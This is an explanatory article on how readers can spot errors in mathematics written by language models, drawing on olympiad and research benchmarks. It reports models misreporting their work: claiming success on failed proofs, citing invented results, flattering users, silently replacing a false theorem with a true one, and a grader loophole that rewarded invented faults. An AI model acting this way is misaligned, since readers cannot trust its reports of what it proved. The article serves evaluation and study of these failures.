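# Warning signs that a language model's mathematics is wrong: neat results, vague explanations, inconsistent answers and appeals to well-known facts

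## The four warning signs and what they can show

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write mathematics ranging from school exercises to research proofs. Some of it is correct and new, but some is wrong and written in the same confident, well-typeset prose. Checking a long proof line by line can take an expert days, so readers first look for warning signs. A warning sign is a feature of a text that a reader can see without checking every step and that indicates a higher chance of error.

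Four warning signs recur in mathematicians' accounts of model output: results that are neater than expected for the problem, vague wording at the step that matters, inconsistent answers to similar questions, and claims that rest on "well-known" facts nobody has checked. All four also appear in correct work, so the chance that work showing one of them is wrong depends on how much more often the sign appears in wrong work than in correct work, and on how often the model is wrong overall.

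### How a language model writes mathematics

A language model produces text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which includes textbooks, papers and web forums. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Recent "reasoning" models write out long working before they answer, and they often test a guess or go back to repair a step as they work. The model generates these checks in the same way as the rest of its text, so they catch many errors but miss others.

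Small error rates compound over a long proof. In a June 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Terence Tao*), the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao gave the example of a 20-step proof with a 10% chance of error at each step. If the errors are independent and the model never repairs one, the whole proof is correct with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the probability is about 82%. Models do repair some of their mistakes, so these figures aren't forecasts, but compounding errors can still make a model that is dependable on short problems unreliable on long proofs.

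### Why a right answer does not need right steps

A final answer is easy to grade. If it is a number, a program extracts it from the model's text and compares it with the known answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "simple but brittle", because a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. Developers therefore often simplify answers symbolically, so that 1/2 and 0.5 match.

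A proof can't be checked by comparing it with a stored answer, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, and one false step can invalidate either one. An expert, a second model trained as a grader, or a proof assistant has to go through the steps. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Tao said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that reinforcement learning needs so many graded attempts that nobody could hire enough people to grade informal proofs.

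Developers therefore relied on rewarding correct final answers, but invalid reasoning can also produce a correct answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct even though the step is invalid. A grader that sees only the answer gives full marks, and training then makes the cancelling more likely, along with everything else in the attempt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) say that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept incorrect proofs as valid, even when the flaws are obvious. When a model had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct, even though a separately trained verifier easily found the faults.

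DeepSeek's remedy was to reward the steps. Experts scored sample proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The team then trained a verifier to predict the score, with reward $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ the verifier's. This reward also had a loophole, because a verifier could earn it in full by giving a flawed proof the correct score of 0.5 and citing a fault that does not exist. The team closed the loophole with another model that checks whether the reported faults are real. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Training can therefore reward valid steps, but only to the extent that the grader checks them.

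What does training on final answers do to the written reasoning? Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured it on 40 tasks, mostly small puzzles. They took two measurements before and after training:

- **Dependence of the answer on the reasoning.** They cut the reasoning short at successive points and recorded how far the model's probability for its final answer moved.
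- **Completeness of the reasoning.** They deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. If the second model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was clear enough to stand alone.

In the main experiment, with a model of 3 billion parameters, the first measure fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and the second in 17. On a matrix-manipulation task, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning collapsed into high-level plans. These models are small, and the largest ones may behave differently. Still, the result complicates using vagueness as a warning sign, because vaguer text went with better answers here. A vague text fails to justify its answer, but the answer may still be right.

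Developers also train models on human ratings, and a rater in a hurry rewards whatever looks right. Tao similarly attributes machine proofs that look "superficially flawless" to training, which has taught the models to produce text that resembles correct text. Models can also please users by approving of their work, and they often do so when users present the work as their own. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, an essay for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot, therefore offers a prompt for getting a second opinion without suggesting whose work it is.

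### The four signs defined

**Neatness** is a result, fit or proof that is simpler or cleaner than the difficulty of the problem leads one to expect. An invented example:

> A circle of radius r has perimeter 2πr; for an ellipse, replace r by the average of the two semi-axes. An ellipse with semi-axes 3 and 1 therefore has perimeter exactly 4π.

For an ellipse with semi-axes 3 and 1, a model might give the perimeter as 4π, or about 12.57. The true perimeter is about 13.36, and no elementary formula gives it exactly. The area of the same ellipse is exactly 3π. Both answers look equally neat, so a reader needs a derivation to tell that the area is right and the perimeter is wrong.

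An explanation is **vague** when a step needs an argument and the text there, however long, doesn't give one. Vagueness does the most harm at a *key step*, meaning a step that isn't routine and that the conclusion depends on.

> Let n be an even number above 2. There are many primes below n, and so many pairs of them. A careful analysis of these pairs shows that at least one pair adds up to n.

The claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, and the phrase "a careful analysis" stands in for everything that is hard to prove. Ten more pages on how common the primes are would not fill that gap. Correct papers also skip steps, with phrases like "a routine calculation shows", and the reader then has to judge whether the missing calculation is routine.

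**Inconsistency** shows up when a reader asks the model a *variant question*, a question close enough to the original that a correct method for one should help with the other.

> There are 120 ways to pick the 3 people out of 10 who will travel.
>
> There are 210 ways to pick the 7 people out of 10 who will stay at home.

Choosing who travels also determines who stays at home, so the two numbers must be equal. A reader who cannot calculate either number still knows that at least one is wrong. The correct number is 120. Inconsistency is the only one of the four signs that can prove an error, and only when the questions are equivalent, because similar questions may have different correct answers. Matching answers prove less, since a model could answer 210 both times.

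**An unsupported premise** is a nontrivial claim that a text uses as background knowledge with neither proof nor reference.

> It is well known that a continuous function has a derivative at all but a few isolated points. Hence f has a derivative somewhere between 0 and 1, and we work at such a point.

The first line is false, because in 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no derivative at any point. Correct papers also often use well-known facts without proof, such as the fact that there are infinitely many primes. The appeal is suspicious when the conclusion depends on a nontrivial claim that has no source. A related sign is the *fabricated citation*, a reference to a work that does not exist or to a statement that the named work does not contain.

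### Signs that mathematicians used before language models

Experts had to sort claimed proofs quickly long before machines wrote any. Many such proofs concern P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counted about one unsolicited attempt a month over the years, then seven in two weeks.

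In January 2008 a preprint claimed a fast algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Several people asked the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson for his opinion, and the author later withdrew the claim because of an error. The episode prompted Aaronson to write a blog post, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, on how to decide from the text alone, in ten minutes or less, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. The list is half a joke, and some of its tests remain much more useful than others now that the writer may be a language model.

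| Sign in the 2008 list | Example or reason in the post | With a language model as the writer |
|---|---|---|
| The authors do not use TeX, the standard typesetting system | It catches "at least 60%" of wrong breakthroughs | Useless: models write TeX fluently |
| The authors misunderstand the question | They take a statement about complexity for one about psychology | Still works |
| The approach would prove something much stronger, perhaps false | A proof that the problem 3SAT is hard would work equally for 2SAT, which is easy | Still works |
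| The approach conflicts with a known impossibility result | Aaronson rejected papers unread because they broke a bound he had proved | Still works |
| The authors switch to weasel words by the end | "We show" becomes "seems to work" | Weaker: wrong model proofs are often confident throughout |
| The paper jumps into technicalities without a new idea | Somebody would already have found a proof by standard manipulation | Weaker: a model can try far more manipulations than people have |
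| The paper does not build on earlier work | Even Wiles and Perelman relied on others | Weaker: models supply references freely, some of them fabricated |
| The paper spends space on standard material | A real proof of P ≠ NP would not start by laboriously defining 3SAT | Weaker: correct model proofs can do this too |
| The paper dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | Experts need no such motivation | Weaker: one line of instruction removes the passage |
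| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | A paper uses category theory to separate two complexity classes | Still works, for a reader who knows the field |

Aaronson considers the last of these the slipperiest of the ten signs, and often the decisive one. He compares it to a blindfolded twenty-minute drive from Boston that the driver claims has ended in Beijing. The passenger sees Chinese signs and cannot refute the driver on the spot, but they are more likely in Chinatown, because the car never crossed an ocean.

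The tests that still work check the mathematics rather than the prose. Tao distinguishes between "local" and "global" errors. A local error is a step that does not follow from the steps before it, and finding it takes close reading. A global error is visible in the argument as a whole, for instance because the same argument would prove something false.

A commenter under Aaronson's post described how the global check applies to claimed proofs that P ≠ NP. The problem 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. There are $2^n$ assignments. The flawed proof eventually contains the claim that ruling out each assignment takes some time, so the total time is exponential. The same reasoning would show that 2SAT, with two variables per condition, takes exponential time, but 2SAT has a fast algorithm that doesn't check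 the assignments one by one. The reader therefore knows the argument is wrong without reading the remaining pages. The check also helps locate the error, which is the assumption that an algorithm must rule out the assignments separately. One author replied to this objection that the lemma held for 3SAT and failed for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm.

The same commenter tied the "too weak" test to Tao's joking "law of conservation of difficulty": if a theorem is truly hard, the hard work must happen somewhere in the proof. Someone checking machine output can therefore look for the step that resolves the difficulty and read it first. Sometimes that step is missing and the result is suspiciously neat, or the step is just a phrase like "a careful analysis".

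Surface features of the writing have been much less useful as warning signs. Tao told Live Science for *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would stress the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Laborious attention to standard material, for example, is weak evidence that a model's proof is wrong, because correct proofs may show it too. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) records complaints by mathematicians that AI proofs in general dwell on trivial details and are "not written for humans".

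Even in 2008 the list gave only rough guidance. Aaronson warned that a paper can fail several tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong. One commenter objected that the celebrated 2002 proof that computers can quickly test whether a number is prime fails three of them, because it has no new idea, builds on no earlier work and uses weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed, because he had seen a big new idea in the paper when he first read it. They disagreed about which signs a correct proof showed, so the result of applying the list depends partly on the reader.

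### What mathematicians report in 2026

In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for students from May 2026, Pavel Etingof of MIT writes that models can solve difficult problems correctly, but can also build wrong arguments on absurd assumptions that are "often tacit and well-hidden". His comic example is the assumption that all odd numbers are prime. He also warns that models produce references that do not exist, cite real papers for statements they do not contain, and misread what papers claim. When an article is behind a paywall, as many older ones are, a model may guess at its contents from the abstract.

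Etingof also recommends an easy first check, which is to give a machine proof to another model before reading it and say that it came from an AI and that you are sceptical. The second model may well find a mistake, and the user can pass the objection back and forth until the two models agree. Etingof adds that their agreement is weak evidence, because models can share training data and make similar kinds of mistakes.

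Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, is harsher about the writing. In *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), Pixton describes model prose as either bloated with unimportant details, with no hint of which ones matter, or compressed until it is incorrect or meaningless. Pixton once asked a model to prove a statement by a particular approach. The result had four nontrivial steps, the first of which contained a small observation that Pixton had missed. Each of the other three relied on a very believable lemma whose justification was either extremely sketchy or wrong. Pixton spent a few days on those lemmas, gave up, and found a better argument to replace them. In this case, vagueness at the key steps correctly indicated a bad proof, though the statement itself was evidently provable.

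A third account comes from Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, which covers the first round of First Proof, a test in which AI companies and others tried to prove ten research lemmas. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the magazine that the models solved perhaps eight between them but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The magazine describes two typical faults: citing a real result as though it were stronger than it is, and making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, a member of the First Proof team, stressed how hard the proofs were to check and said that nobody who knew what the words meant would make such mistakes.

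These are the impressions of a few experts, who mostly gave the models hard problems and did not count how often the signs occurred. Their observations fit the definitions closely. The overstated citation is an unsupported premise with a reference attached, and Pixton's lemmas are an example of vagueness at key steps. The mistake inside a tedious calculation is harder to catch with these signs, because such a passage can be explicit and fully referenced, without a neat result. A reader who relied on neatness, vagueness and missing sources would miss it, but a variant question or a numerical check might expose it.

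### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Two numbers determine what a sign should do to a reader's confidence. The *base rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone looks at a sign. The *likelihood ratio* is how often the sign appears in wrong work divided by how often it appears in correct work. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones, so that its ratio is 3. Here is what happens to 1,000 outputs from a weak model and 1,000 from a strong one:

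| | Weak model: 70% wrong | Strong model: 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs with the sign | 420 of 700 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct outputs with the sign | 60 of 300 | 180 of 900 |
| Share wrong among outputs with the sign | 420/480 = 87.5% | 60/240 = 25% |
| Share wrong among outputs without it | 280/520 = 54% | 40/760 = 5% |

In general, the odds of an error after seeing the sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by the sign's likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 3, the weak model's odds of an error rise from 7:3 to 21:3, or 87.5%, and the strong model's rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The ratio is the same for both models, but an error is less likely in the strong model's case because it makes fewer errors overall.

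Researchers who test error detectors usually report two other numbers. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real faults, and *recall* is the share of real faults that get flagged. In the example, recall is 60% for both models, while precision drops from 87.5% to 25%. Precision measured on a test set full of wrong proofs will therefore overstate a sign's precision on a better model. Aaronson's 60% for the typesetting test was a joking estimate of recall. The test's precision was also high, because very few correct breakthroughs were written outside TeX. Once every output is in TeX, the test flags nothing and its recall is zero. A sign's likelihood ratio, like its precision, can therefore fall when the writers change.

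The base rate of errors varies widely with the task. In the first round of First Proof, the two leading companies' systems had about five or six apparently correct proofs out of ten, so roughly half were wrong. At that rate, a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability of an error to 75%. Pixton cites two major successes of 2026, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, but still puts the success rate on problems one has reason to think hard at "quite low". For human work, Lamport (2019) suggested in *Errors in Proofs* that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem, though the evidence is thin because it comes from the reviews of one careful mathematician, George Bergman.

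Several signs together can be stronger evidence of an error than one. Two signs that each have a ratio of 3 have a joint ratio of 9 if they are independent among wrong outputs and also among correct ones. For the strong model, that raises the probability of an error from 10% to 50%. But an output that is vague at a key step probably also appeals to a well-known fact there. If the second sign appears exactly where the first does, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at the 25% given by the first sign alone. Three out of four flagged outputs are then correct, so checking the flagged step is better than discarding the whole output.

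## Neat answers without a derivation: the 2025 USA olympiad and flawed problems

A model can produce a clean answer without an argument in two main ways. It can extrapolate from a few small cases and state the pattern as a general law, or it can answer a question that has no answer because the problem contradicts itself, omits something essential or asks for a proof of a false statement. Either way, the last line can look exactly like the end of a correct solution.

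### A pattern that fails at the sixth case

Straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, and no three of the lines meet at one point inside the circle. How many regions do the lines cut the disc into?

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 |
| $2^{n-1}$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The count doubles four times in a row, so $2^{n-1}$ is the obvious guess, and it is wrong from six points onwards. The correct formula comes from drawing the lines one at a time. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line it crosses, so the number of regions is 1 plus the number of lines plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points gives a line and every set of four points gives exactly one crossing, so the count is

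$$1+\binom{n}{2}+\binom{n}{4}.$$

For six points that is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

The formula equals $\binom{n-1}{0}+\binom{n-1}{1}+\dots+\binom{n-1}{4}$, and $2^{n-1}$ is the same sum continued past $\binom{n-1}{4}$. With five points or fewer, the extra terms are all zero, so the formula and doubling must agree. The first five cases are therefore no evidence for doubling over the correct formula. Ten points give 256, which is also a power of two, but doubling predicts 512.

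Small cases cannot prove a general law, however many fit it, so a reader who finds a pattern in a model's answer should look for the step that covers every n, such as the rule about lines and crossings here. Computing one or two cases beyond those in the text is a quick further test, since a single counterexample disproves the law.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets top high-school students six problems that require full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to eleven reasoning models, starting within hours of their release. Each model attempted each problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or in the final selection for one. Two of them independently graded each problem out of 7, giving partial credit for real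 progress.

| Model | Average score out of 42 | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| Seven others, including Claude 3.7, Grok 3 and o1-pro | 0.9 to 2.0 | under 5% |

The top four models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Only one of the 168 solutions written by the seven weakest models earned full marks.

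Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models' output almost always included a claim of success, whether the solution was right or wrong, so the claim was almost useless as evidence of correctness. The graders noted two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first faulty step and put it in one of four classes: flawed logic, an unproven or false assumption, a hopeless strategy, or a miscalculation. Flawed logic was the most common. They also noticed that o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial", and that models often claimed that a pattern seen in small cases held in general.

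A solution to Problem 2 by Flash-Thinking, an early reasoning model from Google, shows how this happens. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k below n, every divisor of P of the form $a_kx^k+\dots+a_0$ has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The model assumed that all the roots were real and used 1, 2, …, n as an example. Because these roots are all positive, the coefficients of $(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-k)$ alternate in sign and none of them is zero, which contradicts the condition. The model then presented this example as a proof of the theorem for every polynomial. But when roots have different signs, terms can cancel, as in $(x-1)(x+1)=x^2-1$, which has no x term. A proof has to show that, whatever the roots are, some choice of k of them avoids every such cancellation,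 and the model gave no argument for this.

Problem 5 shows that a pattern can be correct and still leave nearly all the work undone. It concerns the sum

$$\binom{n}{0}^{k}+\binom{n}{1}^{k}+\dots+\binom{n}{n}^{k}$$

and asks which positive whole numbers k make it divisible by n + 1 whatever the positive number n is. When n = 2, the sum is $2+2^k$, which is divisible by 3 only if k is even. This rules out every odd k in one line, and the answer is indeed "all even k". The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 of the 7 points.

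Two models also got the answer itself wrong. QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team, correctly found that the answer was all even numbers but gave 2 as its final answer, explaining that the problem required a single boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that bases the reward on a boxed answer. The original DeepSeek-R1 rejected k = 4 because it miscalculated the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8.

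When the team asked o3-mini to score the solutions, it gave its highest average, 23.8 out of 42, to QwQ, which human graders had given 1.2. The team thinks this was probably because QwQ's attempts were often simpler and so easier for a model to follow. All nine correct solutions to Problem 4, a geometry problem, were long algebraic computations without an elegant geometric idea. The sample is small, but correct solutions in this contest were often inelegant.

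### Which faults are common: 200 proofs

Six problems are too few to show which faults are common. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the RFMDataset, a set of 200 proof problems, 140 from secondary school and 60 from university courses. Ten models attempted each problem once. The best, a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote fully correct proofs for 59.5% of the problems, and the weakest did so for 14%.

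Another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and sorted their faults into ten types. These include over-generalisation, which is drawing a universal conclusion from a few special cases, and vague argument, such as an appeal to intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious". Vague arguments were among the four types that dominated every model's failures, along with logical violations, hidden assumptions and incomplete proofs, and their share tended to rise with difficulty. Over-generalisation was comparatively rare, perhaps partly because a proof problem includes the conclusion to be proved, so the model has no general formula to guess.

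In one of the rarer cases, the task was to prove that an increasing sequence of n whole numbers has at most $(n^2-3n+4)/2$ "interesting" pairs. A pair of terms is interesting if some pair in the sequence lies exactly twice as far apart. DeepSeek-R1 listed the sequences 1, 2, 3; 0, 1, 2, 4; and 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, which have 2, 4 and 7 interesting pairs, as many as the bound allows. It then asserted that adding a term to a sequence of k terms creates at most k − 1 new interesting pairs.

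The examples show that a sequence can reach the bound, but the task is to show that none can exceed it. The asserted step also has a gap, because a new term can make an old pair interesting. In the sequence 0, 1, 3, the pair (1, 3) is not interesting, but adding 5 makes it interesting, since 5 − 1 is twice 3 − 1.

Guo and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on 240 proofs and found strong agreement (a correlation of 0.88), but the judge tended to be too strict. When a model correctly used a nontrivial, unfamiliar theorem without proving it, the judge marked the proof as incomplete. It also rejected a proof of the divisibility test for 11 for using a standard rule about powers and remainders that the question had not listed. Some of the proofs it marked as incomplete were therefore correct. Two other model judges put the leading model's score at 72% and 80% instead of 59.5%,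 so the measured error rate depends heavily on how much background knowledge a judge allows.

Telling a model to avoid these faults may not improve its proofs. The team tried a prompt that required rigour at every step, ruled out "obvious" as a justification and demanded proofs of nontrivial theorems. ByteDance's Doubao model improved from 24.5% to 28%, but o4-mini slipped from 21% to 20.5% and the May version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 37% to 32.5%.

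### How far newer models have improved

These scores are now out of date. MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tested newer models on the 2026 USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.2% for GPT-5.5, 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three models graded the solutions, and the team then reviewed them by hand. The problems were new, so the comparison with 2025 is rough, but the best score rose from 30% to almost full marks in about a year. The MathArena team gives the earlier best as just below 5%, counting only models released before the 2025 contest, though *Proof or Bluff?* includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 25%, among the models released before the contest. A suspiciously neat olympiad solution from the best of the newer models is therefore much more likely to be right than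 one from 2025.

Models kept extrapolating from small cases for longer on research questions. One problem in MathArena's December 2025 set, which was drawn from new papers, concerned networks of one-way links in which each point has at most four links. The task was to find the smallest fraction of points that is always enough to delete to break every closed loop, however the network is built. In 89.6% of attempts, models answered 2/5, which is the fraction needed in the smallest network where every point has four links, made of five points all joined to each other. The correct answer is 3/7, the fraction needed in a symmetric network of seven points.

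Gemini 3 Flash justified 2/5 in over half its responses by citing a 1988 proof by Speckenmeyer, who worked on graphs in the 1980s but proved no such result. GPT-5.2 mostly called 2/5 a known result without giving a source. DeepSeek-V3.2 almost always tried to prove it and failed. None of the 10.4% of attempts that reached 3/7 correctly proved that a larger fraction is never needed, and some also cited invented results. Because bad justifications appeared with both answers, a reader could not use them to work out which answer was right.

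A search could have ruled out 2/5. There are only two ways to join seven points so that each point has four links. Both networks have 14 links, so a program needs to try $2\times2^{14}$ = 32,768 choices of direction. It would find a network that needs three deletions, and 3/7 is more than 2/5.

By August 2026 the best models also made clear when they were guessing. GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers to that month's questions and presented all 13 as guesses. The models tested on the 2025 olympiad had almost never done this.

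### Questions that have no answer

A flawed problem can lead to a neat answer through steps that are individually correct. An invented example:

> A rectangle has perimeter 10 and area 8. Its length and width add up to 5, so their squares add up to 5² − 2 × 8 = 9. The diagonal is therefore 3.

The algebra is right, but no such rectangle exists. The largest rectangle with perimeter 10 is a square with area 6.25. A reader can find the flaw by solving for the sides, which leads to the square root of a negative number. A problem can also give too little information. If it states only that a rectangle's perimeter is 14, a model may assume sides of 3 and 4 and answer that the diagonal is 5, but sides of 2 and 5 also fit and give a diagonal of √29.

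Researchers built several tests of this kind in 2024 and 2025 by adding contradictory conditions to school word problems or deleting necessary conditions. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) review these tests in *BrokenMath* and conclude that even leading models often gave wrong answers. They also criticise the tests because the original problems were easy and many had probably appeared in training data.

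Flaws also occur by accident in problems that experts have reviewed. In *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, an undated essay that names models from 2026, the mathematician Igor Rivin reports on close to 200 problems from a commercial research-level collection, which mathematicians had written and other mathematicians had checked. An automated checker flagged more than half of the problems as not well-posed. Of those flagged, about a third lacked something essential, such as a required symbol, about half had substantive ambiguities, and the rest had cosmetic faults. The model that attempted the problems never replied that it could not answer.

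In one of Rivin's examples, a problem gives the equation $dY/dz = AY$, followed by the word "where" and a large matrix, but doesn't say that the matrix is $A$. It probably is, and a model that assumes so will often be right. Rivin complains that the assumption never appears in the answer, so the reader cannot check it.

Another problem used the term "stable pairs", which has at least three inequivalent definitions, and omitted other data. When asked to check the problem, eight of nine models listed its defects. The ninth, running at the highest reasoning effort, called it well-posed and solved it under one reading.

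Rivin calls the figures preliminary, and the essay promotes a checking tool that Rivin helped build. The flags came from a program, and a second mathematician has not yet reviewed the cases in which the reference answers look wrong. MathArena's experience still supports the general point. Its team once gathered 24 competition problems that the best models had failed to solve, and found on closer checking that half were flawed. That share is high partly because the team chose problems the models had failed, but it shows that a model may fail because the problem itself is flawed.

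### Proving false statements

Unlike an ambiguous question, a false statement is clear and has a correct response, which is to reject it. For the BrokenMath test, Petrov and colleagues had a model turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false theorems, for instance by replacing "find the difference" with "show that the difference is 40". An IMO medallist checked and refined the results. Three statements later turned out to be true or not provably false, and removing them left 501.

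One of them reverses Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO and asks for a proof that every root of P is real. A counterexample is $P = x^2+1$ with $k = 1$. No real polynomial of degree 1 divides it, so every divisor $a_1x+a_0$ has $a_1=0$. The problem's condition therefore holds, but both roots are nonreal.

The team tested eleven models and counted how often each offered a proof of the false statement. It also compared the rates on proof problems whose original, true version the model could and could not solve:

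| Model | False "proofs", all problems | Proof problems whose true version it solved | Proof problems whose true version it did not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.3% | 37.1% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

For most models, the rate rose sharply on problems they could not solve, where a user is most likely to need help. Gemini 3 Pro solved more of the original problems than any other model but gave more false proofs than GPT-5.

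The wording of the request had a large effect. Qwen3-4B, a small model, gave false proofs for 55.5% of the statements, but when the team asked it to prove the opposite, it tried 97.7% of the time. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it cut its rate of false proofs by about 34 percentage points. Asking models how confident they were helped much less. Two Qwen models reported more confidence in their false proofs than in their other answers, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reported about the same confidence in both.

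### One false theorem worked through

MathArena's BrokenArXiv test uses false statements at research level. One, from February 2026, concerns a game called Lights Out. A network has a light at every point, and all the lights are on. Pressing a point switches its own light and those of its neighbours. The network is *extremal* if the only way to turn everything off is to press every point exactly once. The false theorem states:

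> A network is extremal if and only if every point has an even number of neighbours and the network has an odd number of perfect matchings.

A matching is a set of links that share no points, and it is perfect if it covers every point. The true theorem, from a 2026 paper, counts all matchings, including the empty one, while the false version, which sounds just as natural, counts only the perfect ones.

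A square of four points is enough to decide between them. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the player presses point i and 0 otherwise. Each light must change an odd number of times, so modulo 2

$$x_4+x_1+x_2=1,\quad x_1+x_2+x_3=1,\quad x_2+x_3+x_4=1,\quad x_3+x_4+x_1=1.$$

Subtracting each equation from the next gives $x_3=x_4$, $x_4=x_1$ and $x_1=x_2$, so all four values are equal. Three equal values have an odd sum only if each is 1. The player must therefore press every point, so the square is extremal.

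Now count the matchings. The square has two perfect matchings, one for each pair of opposite sides. Two is even, so the false theorem predicts that the square is not extremal, and the theorem fails. Counting all matchings gives the empty one, four single links and two perfect ones, a total of 7. That is odd, as the true theorem requires. (A single point with no links also refutes the false version, but it is easy to dismiss as a special case.)

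Most models found the square. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the statement in only one of four runs. In another it "proved" the false theorem, and in the other two it changed the statement to a correct one without saying so and proved that instead. Such a change is easy to miss because the proof may be valid, so a reader should compare the theorem at the end of the text with the one in the question.

No model rejected another false statement from the same month, about convex sets. The statement was that a certain property of space is equivalent to a certain axiom in every dimension from two upwards. The equivalence holds in the plane, but in three dimensions the property requires a strictly stronger axiom. Most models proved the planar case and extrapolated to higher dimensions without proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro covered this key step with a vague phrase, writing that the result "trivially embeds" into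 higher dimensions.

### False statements and newer models

GPT-5.4, the best model on the March 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv, scored 36.6%, although a model that declined every task would have scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra later got close to full marks on that edition. On the harder August edition, it never claimed to have proved a false statement. In 77 of its 168 responses it identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it reported being unable to prove it. By then, models could run programs during the test, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

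Other strong models still claim false proofs. Under the current scoring, a model that always declines gets 66.7%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% in October 2026, although it answered 83% of that month's research questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2%.

A model that declines everything would be useless, so Dekoninck and colleagues also gave GPT-6.1 Sol the true versions of the September statements:

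| Response of GPT-6.1 Sol | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 2 of 106 | 70 of 106 |
| Admits an incomplete proof | 49 of 106 | 34 of 106 |
| Rejects the statement | 55 of 106 | 2 of 106 |

This model claims a full proof 35 times as often when the statement is true as when it is false, so the claim is now strong evidence that the statement is true. In 2025, such a claim was almost no evidence. The model admits that its proof is incomplete only 1.4 times as often when the statement is false as when it is true, so the admission is weak evidence. The table does not show how many of the 70 proofs are valid.

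The four responses that misjudged whether a statement was true all answered the same question and relied on a well-known theorem from 1996. The question was based on a paper that had just presented a counterexample to that theorem. Checking that the theorem appeared in the literature would not have exposed the error, because the published theorem was false.

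## Two research calculations supervised by experts, in physics and in probability

A research calculation has no known answer to check against, so people often judge it by whether a formula matches a simulation or two derivations give the same number. Such agreement is misleading when the model has adjusted one side to fit the other. In two projects, experts guided a model through a long calculation and recorded its errors, which show how this happens.

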